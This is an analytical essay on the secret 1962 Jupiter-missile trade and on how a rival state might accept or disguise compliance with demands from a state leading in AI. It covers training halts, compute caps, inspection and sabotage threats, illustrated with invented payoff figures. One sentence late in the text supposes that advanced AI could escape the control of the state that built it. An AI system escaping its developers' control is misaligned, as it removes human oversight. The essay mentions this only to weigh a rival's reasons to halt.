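Before the letter went out, the president met with a few of his advisers apart from the rest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy, who was about to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, add an oral message about Turkey. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that the group agreed without hesitation to tell nobody else. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published his account alongside rival accounts by other participants.

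The two men met alone at the Justice Department at 7.45 that evening. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Kennedy began with the lost plane. The generals wanted to fire back, he said, and if they did, a chain reaction could start that would be hard to stop. He then set out the public terms, and Dobrynin asked about Turkey. According to the cable, Kennedy answered as follows:

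- If Turkey was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty.
- Withdrawing the missiles would take four to five months, because of NATO's procedures.
- The president could not say anything about it in public. The NATO Council had formally approved the missiles, and a unilateral announcement would "seriously tear apart NATO".
- Besides the two brothers, only two or three people in Washington knew about this.
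- The president hoped for an answer the next day, but this was "a request, and not an ultimatum".

Dobrynin replied that his government would not accept ultimatums anyway and that it was good the Americans realised this. The request came close to an ultimatum, since Robert Kennedy had just said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published the cable in English in 1994, think the two men agreed on the word "request" to make the deadline less provocative. They also noticed that Robert Kennedy admitted he expected the Soviet Union to retaliate in Europe if the Americans bombed Cuba. A coercer who wants its threat believed would normally play down that danger. By admitting it, Robert Kennedy presented the danger of war as a problem the two governments shared.

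Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, gives a different version. He tells Dobrynin that there can be no quid pro quo made under threat, but that the president has long wanted the missiles out of Turkey and Italy and that they will be gone soon after the crisis. Dobrynin's cable is the better source because he wrote it that night, and because Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter and the memoir's uncredited editor, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" statement that the missiles were part of the deal.

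### Whether the offer changed Khrushchev's decision

The Presidium, as the Soviet leadership's top body was then called, met on 28 October. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) is a translation of notes by an official named Malin. They start with an order to strike back if the Americans attacked, followed by the words "We agree to dismantle the missile installations". Khrushchev then dictated his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's message about his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only in the notes for a later part of the meeting.

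*Unsung Mediator* draws the natural conclusion that Khrushchev decided to retreat before he knew about the offer. He told his colleagues that they had to retreat to save the world from nuclear catastrophe, and Dobrynin's report arrived afterwards and reinforced his decision. He had plenty of reasons to be afraid, since American forces were one step short of readiness for war, and Castro had told him that an invasion was almost inevitable and seemed to be urging a nuclear first strike. He had also been willing to settle without a concession on Turkey on 26 October, before he decided that he could get more.

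The strongest evidence on the other side is a confidential message that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 28 October, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962). In it he said that he had left Turkey out of that day's public letter at Kennedy's request, but that all the proposals in the public letter took into account Kennedy's agreement to remove the Jupiters. If Rusk remembered correctly, Dobrynin called the offer "very important information". Lebow and Stein argue that it gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw, made withdrawing less painful, and succeeded where threats alone might have failed.

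The confidential letter is good evidence that Khrushchev valued the promise, but weaker evidence about why he withdrew. He had an obvious reason to call the promise a condition of the settlement whether or not it had been one, because Kennedy would then find it harder to drop. The item numbers in Malin's notes do not follow the order in which he recorded the discussion (I, V and II in the first part of the meeting, III and IX in the second), and the notes are too short to rule out that Khrushchev knew the gist of Dobrynin's report before he finished dictating.

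Khrushchev had probably decided to withdraw before he heard about the Jupiters, so a small concession might have made no difference to that decision. In the earlier example, compensation worth 15 was enough to make a leader yield, but that leader expected to lose only 40 by refusing. If Khrushchev expected an invasion and perhaps a nuclear war, he might have put his loss from refusing at 200, and he would have withdrawn with or without the offer.

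The offer could still have affected how Khrushchev withdrew. The day before, he had demanded an open trade, and without a private answer he might have asked for it again. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba within a day or two, so even one more round of bargaining would have been dangerous. Robert Kennedy's message gave Khrushchev a reason to accept at once and leave Turkey out of his reply.

### Keeping the promise off paper

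Dobrynin delivered Khrushchev's confidential letter to Robert Kennedy on 29 October, and Kennedy returned it the next day after studying it overnight. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*. Robert Kennedy said twice that the president confirmed the understanding and that the missiles would leave within the time he had given, but without any mention of Cuba. The brothers would not put it in writing, even in the most confidential letters. He said that nobody could know when such a letter might come to light and it could do "irreparable harm" to his political career.

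Dobrynin wanted some assurance that the Americans would keep an oral promise. Robert Kennedy gave his word and said the president had kept an earlier promise to Khrushchev, made in the same way, to remove some American soldiers from Thailand. He also named Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs, as people who could confirm the understanding. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions because he thought a flat refusal would only weaken the promise.

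The Soviet government had no American signature on the deal and no letter about it in American files. If Kennedy had broken his promise, Khrushchev could have accused him publicly, but he could not have proved the charge with a document from Washington. He did have leverage over Robert Kennedy, who had explained how exposure would hurt him. Moscow could also watch the missile sites in Turkey to see whether the Jupiters were removed. The president had his own reasons to remove them, since he thought they were of little military use.

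President Kennedy began denying the trade almost at once. He told Eisenhower that he could not have got into a deal over Turkey, and told Truman that he had rejected one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to their more reasonable position.

### Removing the missiles

*The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by historians William Burr and Leopoldo Nuti, traces how the promise was carried out, using American documents, most of them previously unpublished. It counts nine American officials who knew about the deal, including the president but not Vice President Lyndon Johnson. The nine had to get the rest of the government and two allies to remove the missiles without learning why.

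Of the 45 Jupiters, 15 were in Turkey and 30 in Italy. Khrushchev had asked only about the ones in Turkey, but removing those alone would have looked suspicious. American officials therefore told both allies that they were modernising NATO's nuclear forces by replacing a vulnerable, obsolete missile with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. This was true but left out the deal with Khrushchev. A State Department official worried that a fixed date would suggest a deal, so a planning group decided not to mention 1 April as a deadline. It also preferred "replace" to "withdrawal".

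Italy agreed in January 1963 to give up its missiles, but Turkey took longer. Its defence minister, İlhami Sancar, told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that losing the missiles would leave his country in "aloneness", and its generals delayed. To persuade the Turks, Washington offered early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, reversed planned cuts in military aid, and sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir (Burr and Nuti 2023, part 2).

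John McNaughton, the Defense Department lawyer in charge of removing the Jupiters, did not know why they were being removed. McNamara later recalled telling him not to ask. In *Memorandum from John McNaughton, General Counsel, Department of Defense, to McGeorge Bundy*, McNaughton (1963) reported the dismantling dates and press plans to Bundy, who knew far more about the operation than he did. The State Department told its embassies not to give photographers official help, but also not to stop them from photographing the trucks, because stopping them would create a mystery.

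Work to dismantle the Jupiters began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April. On 25 April, McNamara wrote in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1963) that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" and that the last warhead would leave on Saturday. That Saturday was exactly six months after Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy had promised removal in four to five months, so it was about a month late.

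### The plan for a public trade

In 1987 Rusk revealed that Kennedy had prepared to go further if Khrushchev refused the secret offer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, Kennedy had Rusk dictate a statement by telephone to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official in New York. The statement proposed removing the missiles from both Turkey and Cuba. If Rusk gave a further signal, Cordier would pass it to U Thant, who would present it as his own proposal. Khrushchev accepted the secret offer the next day, and Rusk never gave the signal.

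This would have given Kennedy political cover, because he would have made the trade Khrushchev demanded on 27 October at the request of the United Nations. He would have told Turkey that he could not reject a proposal with world opinion behind it. It would also have given Khrushchev the visible exchange he wanted.

Whether Kennedy would have used the plan is uncertain. Rusk said it was one of several options and Kennedy might first have tightened the blockade to gain time. Rusk is also the only witness to the plan. Cordier died in 1975, and George Ball, Rusk's deputy in 1962, said that everyone at the 1987 conference where Rusk's letter was read, including former Kennedy advisers, was astonished. But Rusk's account fits what Kennedy said to his advisers on 27 October, when he kept returning to the trade's appeal while they argued against it.

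If Rusk was right, Khrushchev may have dropped his demand for a public trade a day or two before Kennedy would have agreed to it. He could not have known that, and waiting to find out would have risked an American attack.

### Whose concession the secrecy hid

Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin only one reason for hiding the president's concession, the harm a public trade would do to NATO, but his remark about his own career shows that he was also thinking about American voters. Congressional elections were ten days away when he made the offer, and the Republicans who had accused the president of tolerating a Soviet build-up in Cuba would have attacked the trade.

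Khrushchev, on the other hand, had to retreat in public, and the secrecy made his retreat look worse. On 27 October he had publicly offered to remove his missiles if the Americans removed theirs from Turkey. On 28 October he agreed to remove them and said nothing about Turkey. Anyone who compared his two public letters would have thought he had dropped his demand overnight and got nothing for it.

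Khrushchev's public gain was the promise not to invade Cuba, which he could present as his reason for sending the missiles. U Thant had suggested this exchange before either leader adopted it. *Unsung Mediator* cites two historians who think a Soviet official may have planted the idea with him so that Khrushchev could see how the Americans would respond. If they are right, both leaders used U Thant to test or present proposals they did not want to make themselves. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to immobilise the American-made Thor missiles in his country under United Nations supervision, to "save the Russians' face". That would have given Khrushchev a visible concession in Europe without involving Turkey, but the crisis was settled before anyone took up the offer.

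The promise not to invade Cuba was weaker than it looked. Kennedy's letter made it conditional on United Nations arrangements for checking that the weapons were gone, and Castro refused to admit inspectors. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, published by The Nation in 2022, calls the guarantee vague. Years later, an American official had to ask for "the precise language relating to our 'understandings'" with Moscow about Cuba. The reply, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, consisted largely of extracts from the 1962 letters.

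Khrushchev could reveal the secret half of the bargain only to his colleagues. Sorensen said that Kennedy had this in mind, because it would help Khrushchev if he could tell the Presidium that the missiles were coming out of Turkey. The promise therefore helped Khrushchev save face too, but only with the small group that could remove him, not with the Soviet public, other communist governments or Castro.

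The trade may not have impressed even Khrushchev's colleagues much, because the Jupiters were poor weapons. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains that they took hours to fire and that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were useful only for striking first, so in a crisis they were more likely to attract an attack than to deter one. Khrushchev called the American pledge to remove them symbolic in his memoirs, since they were already obsolete.

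American officials also argued that Kennedy had conceded nothing because he had already decided to remove the Jupiters, but Bernstein's documents do not support this. Kennedy's administration had installed the missiles in late 1961 to honour an agreement Eisenhower had made, and they became operational only in about July 1962. On 23 August Kennedy's staff asked the Defense Department what could be done to get them out of Turkey, but Bernstein found no order to remove them and no sign of any action by October. Kennedy wanted them gone, but Turkey objected, and he had put up with them for a year because he did not want to seem weak. His concession to Khrushchev was a commitment to overcome Turkey's objection by a certain date.

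### What the secrecy damaged

Castro was furious, but the secret trade explains only a little of his anger. The Cold War International History Project Bulletin describes how Cuban leaders reacted when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles without consulting them. Khrushchev was in a hurry, and he would probably have offended Castro even if he had hidden nothing. His public proposal of 27 October had already shown Cubans that he was willing to trade their protection for the removal of missiles on the Soviet border.

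Turkey and Italy lost some of their trust in Washington. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, talked to Italian leaders in January 1963 and found that "almost everyone" suspected a deal with Moscow. President Antonio Segni was annoyed that his government had learned of the decision three months late. Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara whether there had been a trade, and both denied it. In 1970 the former Turkish leader İsmet İnönü told his parliament that his government had learned during 1963 of a deal between Washington and Moscow.

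Neither Turkey nor Italy broke with the United States over the removal of the missiles, but this does not necessarily mean that Kennedy exaggerated the danger to NATO. Both governments could accept the removal as modernisation, an explanation that was useful to them even if they did not believe it, and both received new weapons or more aid. They would have found it harder to accept an announcement that Washington had traded away their missiles under a Soviet threat. The American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, had warned on 27 October that the Turks would resent such a trade.

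The nine officials kept the deal secret by lying about it. Rusk told a Senate subcommittee in January 1963 that the removal had nothing to do with Cuba, and McNamara gave Congress similar assurances. Others repeated the denial because they believed it. In the 1962 *Memorandum from Cleveland to Rusk, December 18*, Cleveland advised Rusk to remind the world that Washington had never even considered bargaining with the Turkish missiles. Cleveland, who was not one of the nine, was unknowingly suggesting a statement that Rusk knew to be false.

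Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had advised Kennedy to trade the Jupiters. After the crisis, Kennedy secretly arranged for a magazine article attacking Stevenson, according to letters between the journalists involved that the National Security Archive released and Portside (2022) reposted. Kennedy damaged the man publicly associated with compromise to protect the story that he himself had not compromised.

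A volume of Khrushchev's memoirs published in the West in 1974 stated that Kennedy had promised to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. Former American officials continued to say that Robert Kennedy had only passed on information about existing plans, and the matter remained unsettled until Sorensen's admission in 1989, when a leak could no longer harm Kennedy. Khrushchev's disclosure had not helped him, because he no longer held office and the Americans could deny it. The South Vietnamese disclosures of 1975 did not help Saigon either.

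Because the trade was secret, people may also have drawn the wrong lesson. According to *Unsung Mediator*, many early historians of the crisis argued that the threat of force alone had made Moscow back down, and the public came to believe this. Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and Moscow had blinked became the popular summary. A leader who believed it would think a firm threat was enough to make a nuclear-armed opponent retreat, and would see little reason to offer anything in return.

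This argument is convincing about what people believed, but it is harder to show that the belief changed what any particular president did. Johnson is the obvious candidate, since he was never told about the trade and later escalated the war in Vietnam. But he had attended the discussions in October 1962 and had suggested telling the Turks that Polaris would protect them better than the Jupiters, so he knew that Kennedy had seriously considered a trade.

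### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

When the Soviet leadership deposed Khrushchev in October 1964, Polyansky charged in his report that Khrushchev had been forced to accept every American condition. This was untrue if the American promise to remove the Jupiters counts as a concession. Polyansky almost certainly knew about the promise, because Malin listed him among those present on 28 October when the Presidium took up Dobrynin's message.

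Polyansky may have thought that 15 obsolete missiles were too little to mention. Secrecy also made the charge safer to make, since Khrushchev could not answer it without disclosing the trade to the Central Committee, the much larger party body that formally approved his removal. And Polyansky's main complaint was that Khrushchev had been reckless to put missiles in Cuba at all, which a better bargain at the end of the crisis would not have answered.

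Malin listed the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and several senior commanders as present for the first part of the meeting, when Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles, but not for the part in which Dobrynin's message came up. They may have heard about the Jupiters in some other way. If they did not, the officers who had to carry out the retreat did not know that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

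The crisis probably contributed to Khrushchev's fall without causing it. His colleagues waited two years to remove him, and they had stronger domestic grievances. He had split the party's local organisations into industrial and agricultural halves, which threatened many officials' jobs, and he had to buy grain abroad after the bad harvest of 1963. He also made major decisions impulsively and humiliated the people around him. Some of his colleagues had tried to remove him in 1957, five years before the crisis.

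The humiliation over Cuba gave the men who removed Khrushchev a foreign policy charge to add to their others, and it may have made the armed forces less willing to defend him. Revealing the trade probably would not have saved him, since most of these men already knew about it. The trade did nothing for his reputation at home after his fall either. Garthoff notes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that for nearly two decades before 1985, Soviet accounts of the crisis left out Khrushchev's name, and some did not even mention the missiles.

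### What made the trade possible

Kennedy could hide this concession because of what it was and how he could carry it out.

| Feature of the trade | Why it helped |
|---|---|
| There were few missiles. Washington was losing 45 while its strategic missiles were due to rise from 350 to about 800 | Kennedy could give them up without weakening the United States much |
| The missiles were already obsolete, and Polaris could replace them | He had an honest military reason to give for removing them |
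| Removing them was a single act, finished within six months | No later president or Congress had to keep the promise |
| Soviet officials could see whether the missiles had gone | Khrushchev did not have to rely on Kennedy's word for long |
| Nine Americans knew | Each of them had a personal reason to keep quiet |
| Kennedy wanted the missiles out anyway | He had little to gain by cheating |

The most important feature of the trade, which the table omits, may be that Kennedy didn't have to hide the removal of the missiles. Newspapers reported it, Italian and Turkish ministers announced it, and a Polaris submarine made a well-publicised visit to Izmir. Washington and Moscow hid only the connection with Cuba. A concession that must itself stay secret, such as an undisclosed limit on a weapon that the public expects its government to build, would be much harder to hide for years.

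The trade was not easy to carry out. Kennedy needed the consent of two allies, and he had to give Turkey aircraft and aid in return. His generals disliked the trade. Lauris Norstad, the outgoing American commander in Europe, complained that it weakened NATO's nuclear forces, and assigning the Jupiters' targets to other weapons took about 90 days. State Department officials wrote memos against removing the missiles, unaware that Kennedy had already promised to do so. Rumours of a deal began within days.

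Kennedy and Khrushchev also needed each other's silence. Disclosure would have embarrassed Kennedy. Khrushchev would have gained something from it, but the United States would then have kept its missiles in Turkey, because Robert Kennedy had made secrecy a condition of removing them. That condition no longer bound Khrushchev once the Jupiters had left in April 1963, but he still said nothing in public while he was in power. By then he and Kennedy were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and he had more to gain from Kennedy's goodwill than from winning an argument about 1962. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

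## Whether a rival could accept an AI leader's demands

The experiments and case studies described so far concern territory, missiles, alliances and trade. None involves a dispute between a state with far better AI and a nuclear-armed rival, so any conclusions drawn from them about such a dispute are inferences. Writers who discuss this kind of dispute directly offer arguments and formal models, not data.

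It is also uncertain whether any state will get that far ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that some critics put the United States and China only months apart in AI, but reply that a state that fully automated AI research could still leave its rivals far behind.

### Offers that writers on AI have described

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, partly by restricting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated and eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

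In the same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a bargain that the United States could offer China. Once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of advanced AI.

Both proposals offer compensation, and Aschenbrenner's includes an explicit assurance, but his timing makes the offer hard to accept. Once the race was decided, the rival would have the most reason to doubt that the winner would keep its promises, although the threat would be very believable. Everyone would also see the rival sign as the loser. If Washington offered the same terms earlier, the rival could present itself as a founder of the arrangement, but it would have less reason to sign.

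In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes pressuring a rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides. He imagines that advanced AI could help states build defences strong enough to make attack pointless, and inspection systems good enough to show that their weapons are defensive. Governments might still reject this because they don't think it possible, because their armed forces exist to win, or because they don't trust each other.

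Drexler illustrates the stakes with stylised payoffs. Each state gets 95 if both cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both race, neither knows which it will be. A state would therefore have to be more than 97.5 percent sure of winning to expect to do better by racing. This result depends on his assumption that cooperation is worth almost as much as victory. If cooperation were worth only 60, a state that was 80 percent sure of winning could expect to do as well by racing as by cooperating, and an AI leader might be that confident.

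Drexler's method of applying pressure is more relevant to the cost of yielding than his payoffs. He borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises a punishment, and a warning, which describes what will follow from the situation anyway. A government that responds to a warning about the dangers of an arms race has not obeyed anyone. Robert Kennedy did something similar when he described the danger of war to Dobrynin as a problem the two governments shared. Drexler also advises against looking confrontational, and expects some officials in the rival's government to favour the arrangement already. But he adds that if a rival understood the arrangement and still refused it, the other side could take this as a sign of hostility and build up its forces, a warning the rival might find hard to distinguish from a threat.

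### Threats against the AI leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the reverse case, in which rivals threaten the AI leader. They argue that if one country tried to build AI that could give it control over the rest, other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. Here it is the leading country's president who has to worry about being seen to give in.

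Threatening sabotage is a poor way to make a government halt a whole project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection by Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues that a state halting its AI development loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The inequality introduced earlier, V + Y < (p − q) × H, cannot hold if the value of the concession, V, equals the threatened harm, H. The target then never does better by complying, even if the cost of yielding, Y, is zero.

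Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could still discourage the riskiest methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project is worth 100 to the AI leader, that this method accounts for 30 of that, and that sabotage would cause a loss of 100. The chance that rivals sabotage the project is 60 percent if the AI leader uses the method and 10 percent if it does not. By giving up the method, the AI leader loses 30 but avoids an expected loss of 50, so it will give up the method unless the political damage to its president from being seen to yield exceeds 20.

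Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that rivals need not say exactly what would trigger sabotage. Vague limits could help the AI leader's president save face, although Hendrycks and Khoja don't make this argument. A government that quietly avoids a method nobody has publicly forbidden doesn't have to explain a surrender. But once it is using the method, stopping is a visible retreat, as withdrawing his missiles from Cuba was for Khrushchev.

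Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat would not be credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when the other had reached the dangerous stage. If he is right, p is small and the AI leader can ignore the threat.

### Four demands compared with the Jupiters

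Kennedy removed the Jupiter missiles openly in 1963 and hid only the link with Cuba. But Kennedy was the coercer, and an AI leader's rival would be in Khrushchev's position. To save face in the same way, the rival would have to do what the leader demanded openly and hide that it was responding to a demand.

An AI leader might demand that a rival halt a training project (the work of producing a new AI system), cap the computing power its AI developers may use, admit inspectors, or accept the leader's military superiority. The table applies five questions to these four demands and to the Jupiters. The answers for the four demands are judgements, not findings.

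| Concession | Can the state hide it? | Can it give another reason? | Can the other side compensate it? | Can it undo it? | Who has to know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the Jupiters | Only the link with Cuba | Yes, modernisation | Yes, the Soviet missiles left Cuba | Yes, but the missiles were obsolete | Nine American officials knew of the link |
| Halting a training project | The link, and perhaps the halt | Yes, safety or technical problems | Partly, with access to the leader's AI | Yes, but it can't recover the lost time | A few leaders know why, and the engineers know that work has stopped |
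| Capping computing power | The link, but not the cap | Yes, energy or industrial policy | Partly, but not with more chips | Slowly, since it must build data centres | Regulators and every large developer |
| Admitting inspectors | Hardly | Yes, if inspection is mutual | Yes, with access to the leader's sites | Yes, except for what inspectors have learned | Staff at every site and the security services |
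| Accepting military superiority | Yes, if no act is required | Only as restraint | Very little | Perhaps not | Senior commanders |

Of the demands an AI leader might make, halting a project is most like the Jupiter trade. A company could announce a delay and blame technical problems. The engineers who stopped work would not need to know that a foreign government had demanded it, just as McNaughton dismantled the Jupiters without knowing why. But Kennedy gave up missiles he didn't want while the United States was building hundreds of better ones. The rival would be giving up its most advanced project while the AI leader carried on with its own. The Jupiters were also gone in six months, and no later president had to do anything more, whereas a halt would last only as long as each new government kept it up.

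A cap on computing power would have to bind many companies for years, so their managers would know of it and some would complain. An AI leader that controls the supply of chips can partly avoid demanding a cap, because it can limit a rival's computing power without the rival's cooperation. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A government that can't buy chips hasn't agreed to anything, so its leader has no concession to explain. He may even gain by refusing to buy the chips he is allowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions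 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The AI leader would need to demand a cap only on chips that the rival could make itself, but the rival would be proudest of those chips.

Inspection caused trouble in 1962 too. Castro refused to allow it, and Polyansky listed the humiliating inspection of Soviet ships among Khrushchev's failures. The Soviet Union could confirm without inspectors that the Jupiters had gone by watching the launch sites from outside. Data centres are also easy to see, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that their size and heat make them hard to build underground. But a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing, and an inspector who can find that out may also learn how the rival builds its systems and which buildings to sabotage.

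A rival could accept the AI leader's military superiority without taking any action. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, and a rival could similarly go on calling itself an equal while avoiding fights it expected to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can defeat its rivals in other ways but not escape their nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also escape retaliation. A nuclear-armed state might live with subnuclear dominance, much as many states already live with stronger neighbours, but under a strategic monopoly its survival would depend on the leader's goodwill. Secrecy would not help much, since the rival's commanders would know if the leader could find their submarines. If the leader also demanded a public acknowledgement or the dismantling of missile launchers,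 the rival could no longer yield silently.

An AI leader could offer something unrelated to AI in exchange for any of these concessions. Withdrawing an old weapon system from near the rival's borders would resemble the Jupiter missile deal more closely than any form of shared AI access would. The AI leader might no longer need the weapons, the rival could watch them leave, and the president could complete the withdrawal during his term.

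### Inspection makes compliance both believable and visible

Concessions that are easiest to hide from the rival's public tend to be hard for the AI leader to check. If a company quietly stops an unannounced project, its government can hide the concession completely, but the AI leader can't easily tell whether the company has restarted the project elsewhere.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides the problem of how the United States could prove that its own AI was not a threat into two parts. A rival that had promised to halt would face a similar problem. It would have to show that the AI systems the other side knew about were within the agreed limits, and that it had no other advanced systems. The second part is harder, because it might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country to rule out secret data centres.

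If the AI leader can't tell whether the rival has complied, it may carry out its threat anyway, so the rival gains less by complying. Inspection reduces that danger but makes yielding worse for the rival. Suppose the rival's leader values the halted project at 20, and the AI leader threatens a harm of 100 and has a 50 percent chance of inflicting it if the rival refuses. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

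| How the AI leader checks the halt | Value of concession + cost of yielding | Chance of harm if the rival complies | Expected harm avoided by complying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't | 20 + 5 = 25 | 30% | 20 | Refuses |
| Monitoring without foreign staff on site | 20 + 12 = 32 | 15% | 35 | Accepts |
| Foreign inspectors in the data centres | 20 + 30 = 50 | 5% | 45 | Refuses |

The rival's leader refuses both the most secret arrangement and the most believable one, but accepts the one in between. With different numbers, there might be no arrangement he would accept.

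Hendrycks and colleagues suggest upgrading the software in AI chips so that the chips report their location. An AI leader could use this to check that a rival's chips had not moved to a secret site, without sending anyone into the country, but it would not show what the chips were doing. Researchers have also proposed hardware that would limit what a chip can be used for, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. The rival might also suspect that any device the AI leader designed was meant for spying.

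A mediator or matching concessions could make inspectors easier to accept. If the inspectors came from an international body and visited data centres in both countries, the cost of yielding might fall from 30 to 20. The rival's total loss would then be 40, less than the 45 it avoids, and its leader would accept. But the AI leader would have to admit inspectors too. As Patell and Guest point out, developers in the United States may want to keep secret how they make their systems more capable, and the country furthest ahead has the most secrets to protect.

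### How a rival could present compliance as its own policy

A rival's government could describe halting an AI project as its own safety policy. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government that has said this can stop a project as too dangerous without contradicting itself. The Chinese experiments on concessions suggest that giving this reason would make a halt more popular than simply backing down would be, and that public American threats would make it less popular. An AI leader that wanted a halt would therefore do better to demand it in private.

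The explanation would be more convincing if the danger were real. Advanced AI could escape the control of the state that built it, so a rival might have its own reasons to stop. This was less true of Khrushchev's missiles, which endangered the Soviet Union mainly through the American response. But the explanation would be most convincing from a government that already thought the project too dangerous, and such a government would need little persuading to stop.

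The two sides could also accept the same limits. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Neither country would have to stop doing anything, so both leaders could make the promise without appearing to yield. Mazarr thinks such promises would be only a starting point, because the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

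A matching halt would be harder to accept, because if both countries stopped training new systems, the rival would remain behind. Its generals would recognize that the agreement preserved the other side's lead, even if the public thought it fair. The generals might still prefer it to watching the lead grow. The AI leader's president would have to explain why he was giving up an advantage that his own voters and companies valued.

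The rival's public might not care much. Citizens would not see any harm from a delayed AI system, as they would from the loss of an inhabited island, and many would never hear of the delay. The surveys that found anger at concessions asked about territory, attacks or broken public threats, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a concession on a training project that few knew existed. But the public could come to see AI as a matter of national prestige, particularly if their leaders describe it as a race. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz 2026) describes Trump's position as being that beating China is the main thing that matters. A leader who has told his public that the country must win will find it harder to explain why he stopped.

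Even if the public were completely indifferent, an authoritarian leader would still have to answer to his colleagues, who would know about the demand and understand what the project was for. He could tell them what he had received in return, as Khrushchev could tell the Presidium about the Jupiter missiles, but they would then ask what the AI leader would want next.

### Why the rival would fear later demands

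None of these devices reduces the losses a target expects from later demands. Sechser thinks these expected losses are why weak states so often refuse strong states' demands. The AI leader could promise to make no more demands, but Patell and Guest explain why such a promise would be unusually hard to believe. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival if its AI might let it do so.

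One difficulty is that the United States would be making the promise before it had that power. A penalty that would restrain it today might be trivial later, especially if AI had made it much richer. The people in charge could also change their minds or be replaced. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump had two years left in office, after which a rival that had given up its AI project because of that friendship would have to deal with a president who had promised nothing.

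Audience costs would do little to enforce the leader's promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country appeared to benefit. A state that breaks its promises normally loses other governments' cooperation, but a state with overwhelming power might not need it.

Spending money to show good faith would not work either. Suppose avoiding a war with its rivals is worth 50 to the AI leader, and exploiting its advantage later would be worth another 500 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government might give up weapons worth 40 to reassure its rivals. An aggressive government would do the same, because it has even more to gain by keeping the peace until it is ready, so the rivals would learn nothing from the gesture. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit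 that the AI leader would forfeit if it broke its word, since that would cost an aggressive government more than a restrained one. But the deposit would have to be worth more than 500 in this example, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

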